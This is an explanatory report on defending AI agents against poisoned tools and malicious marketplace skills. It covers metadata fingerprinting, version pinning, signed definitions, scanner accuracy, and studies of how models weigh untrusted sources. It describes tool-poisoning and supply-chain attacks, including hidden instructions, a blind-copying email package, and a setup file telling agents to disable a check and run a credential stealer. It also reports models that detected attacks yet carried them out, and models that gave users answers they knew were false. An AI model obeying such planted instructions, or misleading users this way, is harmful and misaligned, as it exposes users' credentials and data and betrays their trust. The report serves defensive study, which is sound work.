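The simplest way for a host to protect an approved tool is to keep a fingerprint of its metadata. When someone approves the tool, the host puts the name, description, input schema and labels in a fixed order and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The host repeats the calculation whenever the server sends its list of tools. If even one character has changed, the codes differ, and the host can withhold the tool until someone has looked at the new entry.

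This stops a publisher from getting a tool approved with a harmless description and adding hidden instructions later, which Invariant Labs showed was possible. The fingerprint has to cover everything the model reads, including parameter descriptions and any guidance the server sends. Otherwise, the publisher can put the new instructions in text the fingerprint doesn't cover.

Comparing fingerprints of the tool entries would not have caught the Postmark copy. According to Snyk, the only notable difference between the last clean version and version 1.0.18 was the hidden address in the code, so the tool entries and their fingerprints would have stayed the same. The version number that the server gave its clients would not have helped either, because it was still 1.0.0 in the code of version 1.0.18.

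A fingerprint can also cause false alarms. If the publisher of the weather tool changes "zip code" to "postcode", the new fingerprint looks as different as if the publisher had added a request for passwords. The host should therefore also save the approved text, so it can show what has changed.

### Pinning the code

Pinning covers the code, which a fingerprint of the metadata leaves out. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of the Postmark copy would not have received the line added in 1.0.16, but would have received it automatically if their host always installed the newest version.

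The pin has to cover the other packages a tool depends on. The Postmark copy lists five, and its settings accept newer releases of each within the same major version. Someone who pinned only `postmark-mcp` could still have received new code from those five packages. A lock file, which records the exact version of every package in an installation, prevents this if the host installs from it.

Pinning does little for a remote server, because the code runs on the publisher's machines. According to Model Context Protocol, publishers can't change a version's entry in the official registry after publishing it, but a remote server's entry contains an address, not the program behind it. Pinning also doesn't prevent outside content from changing, so AIR's skill would have passed even if every host had pinned its file correctly.

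Pinning a tool also blocks security fixes until someone updates the pin, and an old bug from an honest publisher may become a greater risk than a bad update.

### Signing the definition

The host can't determine who made a tool from a fingerprint or a pin. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in 2025, uses signatures to identify the publisher. The publisher signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool requests, with a private key. Before showing the tool to the model, the host uses the publisher's public key to confirm who signed the definition and that nobody has altered it. To change the definition or request more permissions, the publisher must issue a new signed version, and the host then asks the user to approve the tool again.

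This would stop an outsider from passing off an altered definition as the publisher's own. It would also make a copied name less useful, since the impostor couldn't sign with the real company's key.

But a signature only identifies the holder of a key. The developer of the Postmark copy could have created a key and signed the package, and the host would have found the signature valid. To detect the copy, the host would have needed to know which key belonged to Postmark and to accept only that key. A public key posted on the company's own domain, like those the MCP Registry uses, is one way to establish which key is Postmark's.

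The signature also protects only what the publisher signed. If it covers the tool's definition but not its code, the publisher can change the code to add a hidden recipient to every email without invalidating the signature. A thief who has the publisher's private key can sign anything, and so can a publisher who turns against its users.

### Reviewing a tool again after a change

The other methods can show that something has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable. For a small update, the reviewer can look only at the differences between the old and new versions. The change in the Postmark copy would have been easy to judge, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an email tool to blind-copy a fixed outside address. Koi says its own system flagged the package when version 1.0.16 changed the tool's behaviour.

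The difficulty is the number of updates. The developer went from version 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 in about two days. A person approving each release would soon have been tempted to stop reading, and a malicious publisher can publish harmless updates until that happens.

A host can reduce the work by waiting. The Postmark copy was on npm for about ten days, so a rule to install only versions at least two weeks old would have kept it out without anyone reading its code. The rule works only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime, and it needs an exception for urgent security fixes. The host should also check public lists of malicious packages before it installs anything. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in one such list, identified 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, but the entry appeared on 26 September, after the package had gone from npm.

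A review also needs a trigger, but the host may get no sign when an operator changes the code on a remote server or when a page that a skill links to changes. The host can review these tools on a schedule instead, but an attacker who knows or guesses the schedule can restore the harmless version before each review.

### Malicious from the first day

All of these defences compare a tool with the version that someone approved, so they don't detect harm that was already in that version. The harmful version of the Postmark copy was available for most of the package's time on npm. If a company had approved it on 20 September and nothing had changed afterwards, the metadata would have kept matching its fingerprint, the pin would have held the code at a version with the hidden address in it, and a signature by the developer would have remained valid, so nothing would have prompted a second review.

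The first approval therefore needs evidence that does not come from the publisher. If a tool uses a company's name, the company's own documentation may quickly show whether the tool is really the company's. That check won't catch a dishonest publisher who writes an original tool under its own name. Where the code is available, someone can read it before approving the tool. A remote tool still needs trial calls and limits on what it receives, even if its publisher's name is confirmed and it has a long, clean history.

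## Skill marketplaces: what scanning finds and what a warning is worth

For a new skill, a marketplace's security scan is often the only evidence that doesn't come from the publisher. Most scanning is automated because marketplaces receive far more skills than people could read. But scanners count very different things, so an agent needs to know what a label like "passed" or "flagged" means before relying on it.

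### How marketplaces vet skills

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the marketplace reviewed skills in May 2026. Three scanners examined each skill's files. VirusTotal checked them with about 70 antivirus engines, which mostly look for signatures of known malware. The second scanner used fixed rules to look for dangerous patterns in the code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model, looked for risks specific to agents, such as a skill that requests more access than it needs. A language model then weighed the results and classified each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub has since added a fourth scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.

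According to OpenClaw, these reviews mainly check whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and content are consistent. Powerful functions are not bad in themselves, since many useful skills need them. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also warns that a skill with a good result may still be unsafe.

Vercel's skills.sh marketplace shows results from three outside scanners, but it fetches each skill from GitHub at installation, so a publisher can change the skill after the scan. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP's documentation describes a scan at installation.

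### Five checks an agent can make itself

ClawHub also has a language model run five checks on each skill and mark each check "OK", "Note" or "Concern". *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks. An agent can run the same checks if it can read the skill's files. The examples here are for an imaginary weather skill.

| Check | Question for the agent | Example of a concern |
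|---|---|---|
| Purpose and capability | Do the files do what the description claims, and nothing unrelated? | Code that reads saved browser passwords |
| Instruction scope | Do the instructions stay within the task? | An order to search the user's home folder |
| Install mechanism | What does the agent have to download or run first? | A command that fetches a program from an unknown address and runs it |
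| Credentials | Does the skill need every key or password it requests? | A request for a mailbox token |
| Persistence and privilege | Does the skill stay active after the task or change things outside its own folder? | A script that starts whenever the computer does |

A skill's purpose affects whether its behavior is alarming. One security checker reviewed on ClawHub searched the user's settings files and logs for exposed tokens, which would be alarming in a weather skill. It got an OK for instruction scope because the search fit its purpose and it ran only local commands that read files and sent nothing out. It also got an OK for its install mechanism, because there was nothing to download, and for credentials, because it requested none.

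Among the software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues examined on ClawHub, 68% received an OK for their install mechanism, but only 33% did for credentials and 23% for instruction scope. About a quarter received a "Concern" for instruction scope, so that rating alone doesn't mean a skill is an attack.

The weakness of all five checks is that the publisher writes the stated purpose and can choose one that explains the theft. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a skill that claimed to prepare software for deployment by packaging its configuration files and uploading them to "team shared storage". It collected every common type of credential file and uploaded them without asking. The skill did roughly what its description said. As with a tool's permissions, the agent should therefore start from the user's task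 rather than the stated purpose, and find out who owns the storage before uploading anything.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A malicious skill is one that its publisher designed to harm the user. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, such as careless handling of passwords, even if its publisher is honest. Published figures often don't distinguish clearly between the two.

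*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted vulnerabilities in a broad sense. A skill could be included just because it did not fix the version of a package it used, and the scanner could not reliably separate deliberate malware from careless code or from patterns that might merely enable harm. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) counted skills that researchers at the security firm Snyk had confirmed by hand as malicious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also counted skills they had confirmed by hand, after their detector, *MALSKILLS*, flagged them in a much larger collection. Pandey and colleagues used automated judgments of intent. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered malicious skills from public registries to test scanners and did not measure how common such skills are.

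| Study | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Automated verdict of suspicious or malicious | 338 (5.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Flagged by the detector | 620 (0.41%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Confirmed malicious | 400 (0.27%) |
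| Guo and colleagues | No total | Malicious skills collected | 703 |

Liu and colleagues found patterns that strongly suggested malice in 5.2% of skills, and they did not confirm each case, so the first figure does not mean that a quarter of skills are attacks. Researchers sometimes confuse skills that have a security issue with skills that are malicious. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk's research as documenting 1,467 malicious payloads, but Snyk reported 1,467 skills with a security issue and 76 confirmed malicious.

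The confirmed counts are minimums, because the reviewers looked only at skills that a scanner had already flagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review all of those. Their rate may also be higher because they scanned ClawHub in early February, during a wave of malicious uploads. At least one publisher had created more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

The figure of 703 is also hard to interpret because many of the skills repeat each other. Two accounts published 81% of them, and most belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency. After removing exact copies, Yang and colleagues had 193 skills left and confirmed that 148 of them were malicious.

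In the study by Pandey and colleagues, about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were attack tools published openly, such as those security testers use. The researchers also read 140 randomly chosen skills with a benign verdict and found no missed threats. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.1%, or 125 of the 5,971 benign verdicts.

A skill can also be risky without being malicious. Seven in ten of the listings that Pandey and colleagues examined had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands. Of those that could harm the user most, four in five had a benign verdict. The share of malicious skills did not rise or fall consistently with popularity.

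### Reading the project around a skill

Many skills are part of a larger software project, which can explain behaviour that looks strange in isolation. A skill that deletes database records, for example, is less surprising inside a database project. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how much this context changes the assessment of a skill.

The share of skills initially flagged was 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A language model then compared each skill flagged by both Cisco's scanner and the study's own model-based analysis with the documentation and code in the skill's GitHub repository. Of the 2,887 skill-repository pairs evaluated, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

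This is good evidence that scanners produce many false alarms, but it does not mean that ClawHub's 46.8% would fall to 0.52%. The researchers left ClawHub's skills out of this part of the study because those skills had no GitHub repository to examine. They also gave the model at most three code files from each repository, and only about the first 100 lines of each file. Two reviewers checked the results by examining 18 flagged repositories and judged them all benign, but a sample that small cannot by itself rule out a malicious share of up to about 15%.

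An attacker can also forge this context, most easily by copying a real repository. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a repository could look harmless while hiding malicious behaviour elsewhere.

### Finding the lines that matter

A harmful instruction may be one line in a long, otherwise useful skill. Reading everything with a strong model is expensive, and the model can miss the dangerous part in a long text. Etteib and colleagues built a detector that uses a small model to select the parts for a stronger model to read.

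The detector first divides the skill into pieces such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small language model then reads the whole skill, and the detector measures how much attention each piece receives. Attention is a set of numbers inside the model that determine how strongly each piece of text influences the processing of the rest. The researchers reasoned that an instruction can't control an agent without drawing its attention. The detector sends the five pieces that receive the most attention to a stronger model, which judges whether any are malicious.

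In the laboratory, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills (52%) with no false alarms among 120 harmless ones. Passing ten pieces to the stronger model raised the number caught to 12 (57%). When the stronger model judged every piece, only 10 were caught. With so few malicious skills, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reviewed 359 flagged by the detector or by the stronger model reading whole skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were attack tools that did not target their own users, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining 121. The reported precision of 83% counts only the first two groups, and malicious skills made up 36% of all 359.

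The detector found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, and the stronger model found 81 by reading each skill in full. The difference was greatest for skills that posed as harmless, where the detector found 68 of 82 and the full reading found 37. The detector's whole scan also cost less, about $34 instead of $76. But the share of all malicious skills in the marketplaces that each method found is unknown, because the reviewers would not have seen a skill that both missed. The detector also checks mainly instructions, so it could miss malicious code in a separate script.

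### A copied project with 1.7 million installs

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a July 2026 campaign in which an attacker used a copied project to steal credentials through skills.sh. On 2 July, the attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless at that point.

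On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for the agent to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker. By then the skills were on the marketplace's trending list, so they had gained some of their popularity before they became harmful. Like the email tool and the swapped skill in the previous section, they would have passed an honest review at first.

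The marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the group of skills by 2 August. This total is not the number of victims, because it combines installs of several related skills, one user can install a skill many times, and some installs date from before the attack. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies already on users' machines remained.

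The same attacker put two packages on PyPI, a catalogue of Python software, where researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. Zenity (2026) announced this research together with its own service for testing skills, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other scanners miss attacks. The dates and the code are still strong evidence that this attack went unnoticed for too long.

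An agent could have noticed the attack by checking the install mechanism, because the setup document contained instructions to turn off a security check and run a program straight from the internet. But the main skill files described ordinary tasks and only referred to that document. Agents usually wait to open a skill's extra documents until they need them, so an agent that checked only the main file would have found the command in the middle of a task. Agents should read every file in a skill before using any of it. Checking the repository would have given false reassurance, since nearly all of its contents came from the real project.

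### What a warning is worth

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 tools in a catalogue are harmful. A scanner catches 44% of the harmful tools and wrongly flags 7.2% of the harmless ones, the same rates as the pattern scanner in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 716 | 738 |
| Passed | 28 | 9,234 | 9,262 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 22 of the 738 warnings, or about 3%, are correct. The scanner is much more likely to flag a harmful tool than a harmless one, but most warnings are still for harmless tools because there are so many more of them. Passing the scan lowers a tool's chance of being harmful only from 0.5% to 0.3%.

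Both results fall between the earlier example's limits of 0.26% for free use and 5.3% for refusal, so the agent should restrict the tool whether it passed the scan or not. On those figures, refusing all 738 flagged tools would be a mistake, because restricted use would gain 358 units from the harmless tools and lose 198 to the harmful ones.

The 0.5% share of harmful tools is an assumption. If the true share were 0.27%, the rate Wang and colleagues confirmed, fewer than 2% of warnings would be correct. If it were 1.9%, the rate Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed, about 11% would be correct.

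The 44% is also uncertain, because it comes from test scenarios, not real attacks. Newer scanners that use language models do better in tests, as these results from Yang and colleagues show. The last two columns again assume that 0.5% of tools are harmful.

| Scanner and model | Harmful skills caught | False alarms | Chance of harm if flagged | Chance of harm if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.04% |
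| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 2.1% | 0.04% |

On these figures, an agent could use a skill freely after either scanner passed it. It should refuse a skill that skill-vetter flagged, but a SkillSpector flag would justify only restricting the skill, because that scanner flags so many harmless ones. ClawHub's own fixed rules produced no false alarms among 591 harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, so a pass from them is almost no evidence that a skill is safe.

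Test results like these may not carry over to a real marketplace. Wang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in their test. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in their collection of 150,108 skills, but it flagged only 620. Of those warnings, 65% were right, so the actual false-alarm rate was about 0.15%. The harmless skills in the test probably looked more suspicious than ordinary ones. Other scanners may do worse in the field than in tests. Guo and colleagues found that the share of malicious skills a scanner caught could change by as much as 66 percentage points depending on which skills they tested it on.

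### Reading the reason behind the label

"Flagged" can mean several things even within one marketplace. In the snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues studied, a language model classified 25,504 (38%) as suspicious and 206 (0.3%) as malicious. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but only 7% of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious ones. This is partly because VirusTotal looks for malware and SkillSpector mostly for excessive access. The model had been given the scanners' results, so its verdicts can't establish which scanner was right.

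An agent should refuse a skill with a malicious verdict unless a person has reviewed it, but treat a suspicious verdict as a reason to look closer. Waiting for scanners to agree would be a poor rule, because all three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 82% of the skills with any flag had only one flag.

The reason for a warning is often more useful than the warning itself. When Yang and colleagues examined the findings behind false alarms, 36% concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's machine. One scanner flagged a telephone service's skill for sending an API key to the company that issued it, which is how the user logs in. An agent can recognise this as harmless by checking where the key goes, and would have good reason to refuse if the key went to an unrelated address.

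A pass can also hide a useful finding. In 324 of the 412 cases where AI-Infra-Guard missed a malicious skill, its model had detected a threat and then discarded the finding. The agent may never see such a finding, since OpenClaw says ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of its public summary. An unchanged skill can also get a different verdict when it is scanned again. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict, and most of those that changed were already borderline.

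As with any certificate, the agent's host should get the scan result directly from the marketplace and confirm that it covers the exact version it is about to install. A clean result for the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July would have been correct that day but useless six days later.

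## Do models act on the warning signs they can detect?

In a few of the tool-poisoning runs described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised an attack and then carried it out. In experiments on how models weigh sources and evidence, models also detected problems without acting on them. Those experiments did not test the choice of an unfamiliar tool, but they show which kinds of warning models use and at what point they fail to act on a correct judgment.

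### One statement, two labels

A host can tell an agent where text came from, for instance by labeling a tool's description as the claim of an unverified publisher. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested how much such a label affects a model's next action. They prepared 450 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and code editing, each with one right action. For each task they checked the choice of tool and two of its arguments, which gave 1,350 decisions per model.

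The researchers then added one statement to the context and labeled it either TRUSTED_CURRENT or UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL, keeping its wording, its position and the instructions the same. Under those instructions, user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies could settle a decision, but outside notes could not. In one task, the right action was to exchange some items. The supporting statement was that the customer had requested an exchange, and the competing statement was an order to cancel the purchase.

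To measure a model's support for the right answer, the researchers used the score

Σ log(*q* / (1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the probability the model gives to each successive piece of the answer. On average, a competing statement lowered the score by 2.079 when its label was trusted and by 1.098 when it was untrusted. Suppose the answer is a single piece of text that the model would otherwise choose with 90% probability. Those changes would reduce the probability to 53% and 75% respectively. The untrusted label therefore removed about half of the statement's pull, although the instructions gave an untrusted statement no say at all.

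The effect on actions was smaller. Changing the label changed the model's decision in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. Switching a competing statement from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of decisions and turned 1.2% from right to wrong. But models still chose wrongly in 9.5% of cases with an untrusted competing statement, compared with 6.7% when the researchers added no statement.

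The untrusted label's effect varied widely across the five models. Llama 3.3 70B made errors in 14.7% of cases with the trusted label, 7.4% with the untrusted label and 6.1% with no statement, so the untrusted label almost cancelled the statement's effect. The label made almost no difference on Qwen3-30B, where the corresponding rates were 6.3%, 6.0% and 2.0%. All five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

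Explaining the label mattered at least as much as adding it. When Liao and colleagues removed the instructions about which sources could settle a decision, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, only one percentage point below the rate with a trusted statement. A host that marks a publisher as unverified should therefore also state which decisions that publisher's statements cannot settle.

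Untrusted text can also have an influence that appears only when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user authorised two bags, while an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly answered two. When the researchers deleted the user's authorisation, it answered four, and when they also deleted the old preference, it answered two again. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. An agent considering an unfamiliar tool may similarly have little evidence besides the publisher's text.

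The labels in this experiment were plain text next to the statement, so a dishonest publisher could type the same words into a tool's description. A host would have to put its own label outside the publisher's text and remove any imitations from that text.

### Impossible statistics, alone and in a discussion

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models act on flaws in the content as well as on labels about its source. They gave six models an invented workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a best estimate of that number. The topics were a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

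Only one source, an analyst, varied how it presented its claim. In the retention case, the analyst gave a figure of 75%, either alone or with a plausible method based on 2,400 customer accounts. The analyst could also add a 95% confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty in an estimate. The valid interval was 72% to 78%, while the impossible one was 74.97% to 75.03%, more than 50 times too narrow for 2,400 accounts.

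The researchers measured the analyst's influence with an index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the other three sources give 45%, 48% and 45%, their average is 46%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that adopts the analyst's 75% scores 1, and one that answers 60.5% scores 0.5.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method gained the analyst about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones. Models did notice some bad evidence, since technical jargon unrelated to the problem gained the analyst almost no extra influence.

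The results behind this average differ widely by topic. This table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 identified the exact flaw when it reviewed the claim alone, and the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the discussion. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

| Topic | Flaw identified alone | Share with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
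| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising return | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention case, Opus gave the analyst neither more nor less credit for the impossible interval. In the advertising case, the flaw was a probability too small for the experiment's design. Opus rarely noticed it even when it saw the claim alone, so it failed mostly because it didn't detect the flaw. The disease prevalence case is the clearest example of a model failing to use what it could detect. Opus almost always recognised that the reported correlation was too high when it saw the claim alone, but in the discussion that correlation gave the analyst more influence than a realistic one did.

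The models' written reasoning shows the same gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible retention interval in 29% of cases but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one of these cases, it wrote "Something seems off" about the interval, then moved its estimate most of the way to the analyst's figure.

Pradhan and Goley looked for a cause inside two of the open models. They trained simple classifiers to tell valid statistics from impossible ones using the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged about 0.87 when the claim stood alone and between 0.52 and 0.56 when it appeared in the discussion. This result is consistent with the models not checking the statistics while settling a disagreement, but the models may have encoded the information in a form the classifiers could not detect.

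Tool publishers always have an interest in the agent's choice, so findings about conflicts of interest apply to them. Some versions of the discussion disclosed such a conflict, such as an advertising agency using its own favourable figures to seek a larger contract. These disclosures moved the index by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for adding a plausible method and valid statistics to a bare claim.

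### What a checklist changed

The researchers then tried prompting the models to check their sources. Asking them to think critically about all sources had almost no effect. The most detailed prompt was a checklist of the kinds of flaws in the experiment's sources, such as a range too narrow for the sample size, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. This was deliberately unrealistic, since writing such a list requires knowing the flaws in advance. The table shows the analyst's index before and after the checklist.

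| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 to 0.28 | 0.68 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 to 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 to 0.26 | 0.58 to 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 to 0.38 | 0.40 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
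| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics appreciably less also trusted the valid ones less. For Sonnet, the checklist cut the influence of valid statistics by about two fifths. This is probably because a model told to look for flaws will find some in anything. When the six models reviewed claims one at a time, they criticised every valid claim too.

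That description is too harsh, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. The checklist made the models somewhat better at telling good evidence from bad (sensitivity) and also changed how readily they trusted anything (criterion).

### Many copies of one claim

If five marketplaces copy their listing for a tool from the same registry entry, an agent may mistake the listings for five independent endorsements. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) studies this mistake with written claims. In a typical scenario, several web pages date the founding of an invented town to 1204, but all of them trace back to an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. In the matched controls, at least two independent records support the claim.

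Seven of the twelve models presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of the 100 scenarios. The other five did so in at most 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the 96 controls, so they were not cautious about everything.

A further test varied only the citations, so that the pages rested on either one origin or two. Every page had the same neutral style and no admission of guesswork. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with one origin and 93 with two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five careful models, accepted 53 with one origin and 62 with two. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively because of the citations alone.

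Most models therefore need a written warning. When a page explicitly described the figure as unverified, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims. A malicious publisher is unlikely to include such a warning, so the host would have to work out that five listings share one origin and write that next to the tool.

### Losing a correct verdict on the way

A model can also reach the right verdict but fail to carry it into the next step. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a full list of which pages cited which, and it still presented the weak claim as established in 22 of 30 scenarios. When they told it that the claim was weakly sourced, it didn't present the claim as established in any scenario.

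They then split the work into two steps. A model first read the pages and wrote a summary, then answered from the summary without access to the pages. The table shows how many of 100 weak claims each model recognised when asked directly, and how many it presented as established in the second step.

| Model | Recognised as weak | Established, from its own summary | With its own label attached | With a label from Claude Opus |
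|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o detected almost every weak claim, but its summaries left out or softened the problem. Attaching GPT-4o's own one-field verdict corrected nearly all of these summaries. With labels from Opus, all four models also accepted every well-supported control, so the labels did not make them needlessly cautious.

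The models followed wrong labels just as consistently. When a deliberately weak model labeled a weak claim as well supported, the answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases. A system that passes labels from one model to another is therefore about as good as the model that assigns them.

### Believing what the tool returns

An agent's doubts may affect its behavior even less once it has called a tool. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested agents that sorted research papers by subject with help from a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the citation links between papers. An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network at least 97.6% of the time. The tool also offered a separate score indicating when its prediction was probably wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent made only one call and never checked the score.

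Agreement with the tool rose from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter version, so Wang and Vemuri concluded that stronger models defer more. That conclusion holds only within a narrow range. All of these models are small, the instructions told the agents to consult the tool, and agreement had already reached 97% at 3 billion parameters. Two models of about 7 billion parameters from other developers agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time.

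However, in the broader tests in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models and found that larger models generally adopted fewer of the errors. Adoption rates were still high on average. Agents repeated plausible false information in 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from another model's summary and 35.5% when it came from a program that ran calculations.

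Agents search for things they don't know, so believing a search result is often reasonable. Mistakes are more telling when the model had answered the question correctly without the tool. In a smaller test, false search results led GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 to replace between 33% and 40% of those correct answers with false ones. All 14 models in the main test knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing altered search results. Some models wrote the correct answer in their reasoning and then gave the user the false one without a warning.

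Telling models to verify results reduced these errors for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct. This outcome is more encouraging than that of the checklist experiment, perhaps because an agent with tools can run another search or redo a sum. Notes on a result's source and reliability helped modestly, and a plain "Low" or "High" reliability label helped somewhat more.

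Agents seem to respond less to missing evidence than to conflicting evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software. They were good at assessing a proposed action on paper but worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. They sometimes went ahead even though the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence, and they reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request. With an unfamiliar tool, missing evidence may be the main warning, as when Postmark's documentation did not list the copied package.

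### What applies to choosing a tool

The finding on labels probably carries over best to tools, because the model reads both tool descriptions and labelled notes as text in its context. But Liao and colleagues kept the tool entries fixed, so they did not test labels on tools. Their result suggests that marking a publisher as unverified will reduce the influence of its tool description but not eliminate it.

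The finding on statistics fits Faghih and colleagues' result that claiming ten million users for a tool worked no better than claiming ten thousand. In both experiments, the presence of a number seems to have mattered more than whether it made sense. A tool description with precise but baseless test results might therefore be persuasive, though neither experiment tested this.

The comparison is also weaker because the models in the discussion had to produce an estimate, whereas an agent can reject a tool and choose another. An overly narrow confidence interval is also a subtler flaw than an order to copy a private key. Claude Opus 4.8 often refused in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, which shows that a strong model can act on blatant signs. The gap between detecting a warning and acting on it is likely to be wider when an agent has to infer the warning, as with an unlisted publisher or a permission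 the task does not need.

An agent can also confuse needing a tool with trusting it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found a gap between recognising whether a task requires a tool and acting on that recognition. An agent that decides well when to use a tool may still pick a harmful one.

### Assessing the tool before the task

These results suggest deciding whether to trust a tool in a separate step rather than in the middle of the task. The host would first collect the facts it can check itself, such as the verified publisher name and the scan result for the exact version. A separate model call would then be given those facts, the tool's entry and a short list of what the user's task needs. It would only choose whether to use the tool, test it, restrict it, ask the user or refuse, and give a reason.

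The host would store the answer in a fixed field attached to the tool, with an instruction explaining what the answer requires. For the weather tool that requested mailbox access, the field might read "restrict: send the city only, withhold the mailbox token". The working agent would follow this verdict and would not have to judge the publisher's text again during the task.

The reviewing model could easily become too suspicious. If it raises a concern about every tool, as the six models did with every valid claim, its concerns don't help the agent decide which tools to trust. It may help to ask narrow questions, such as which requested permission the task does not need. It may also help to ask in both directions, as Shi and colleagues did when they compared descriptions with code.

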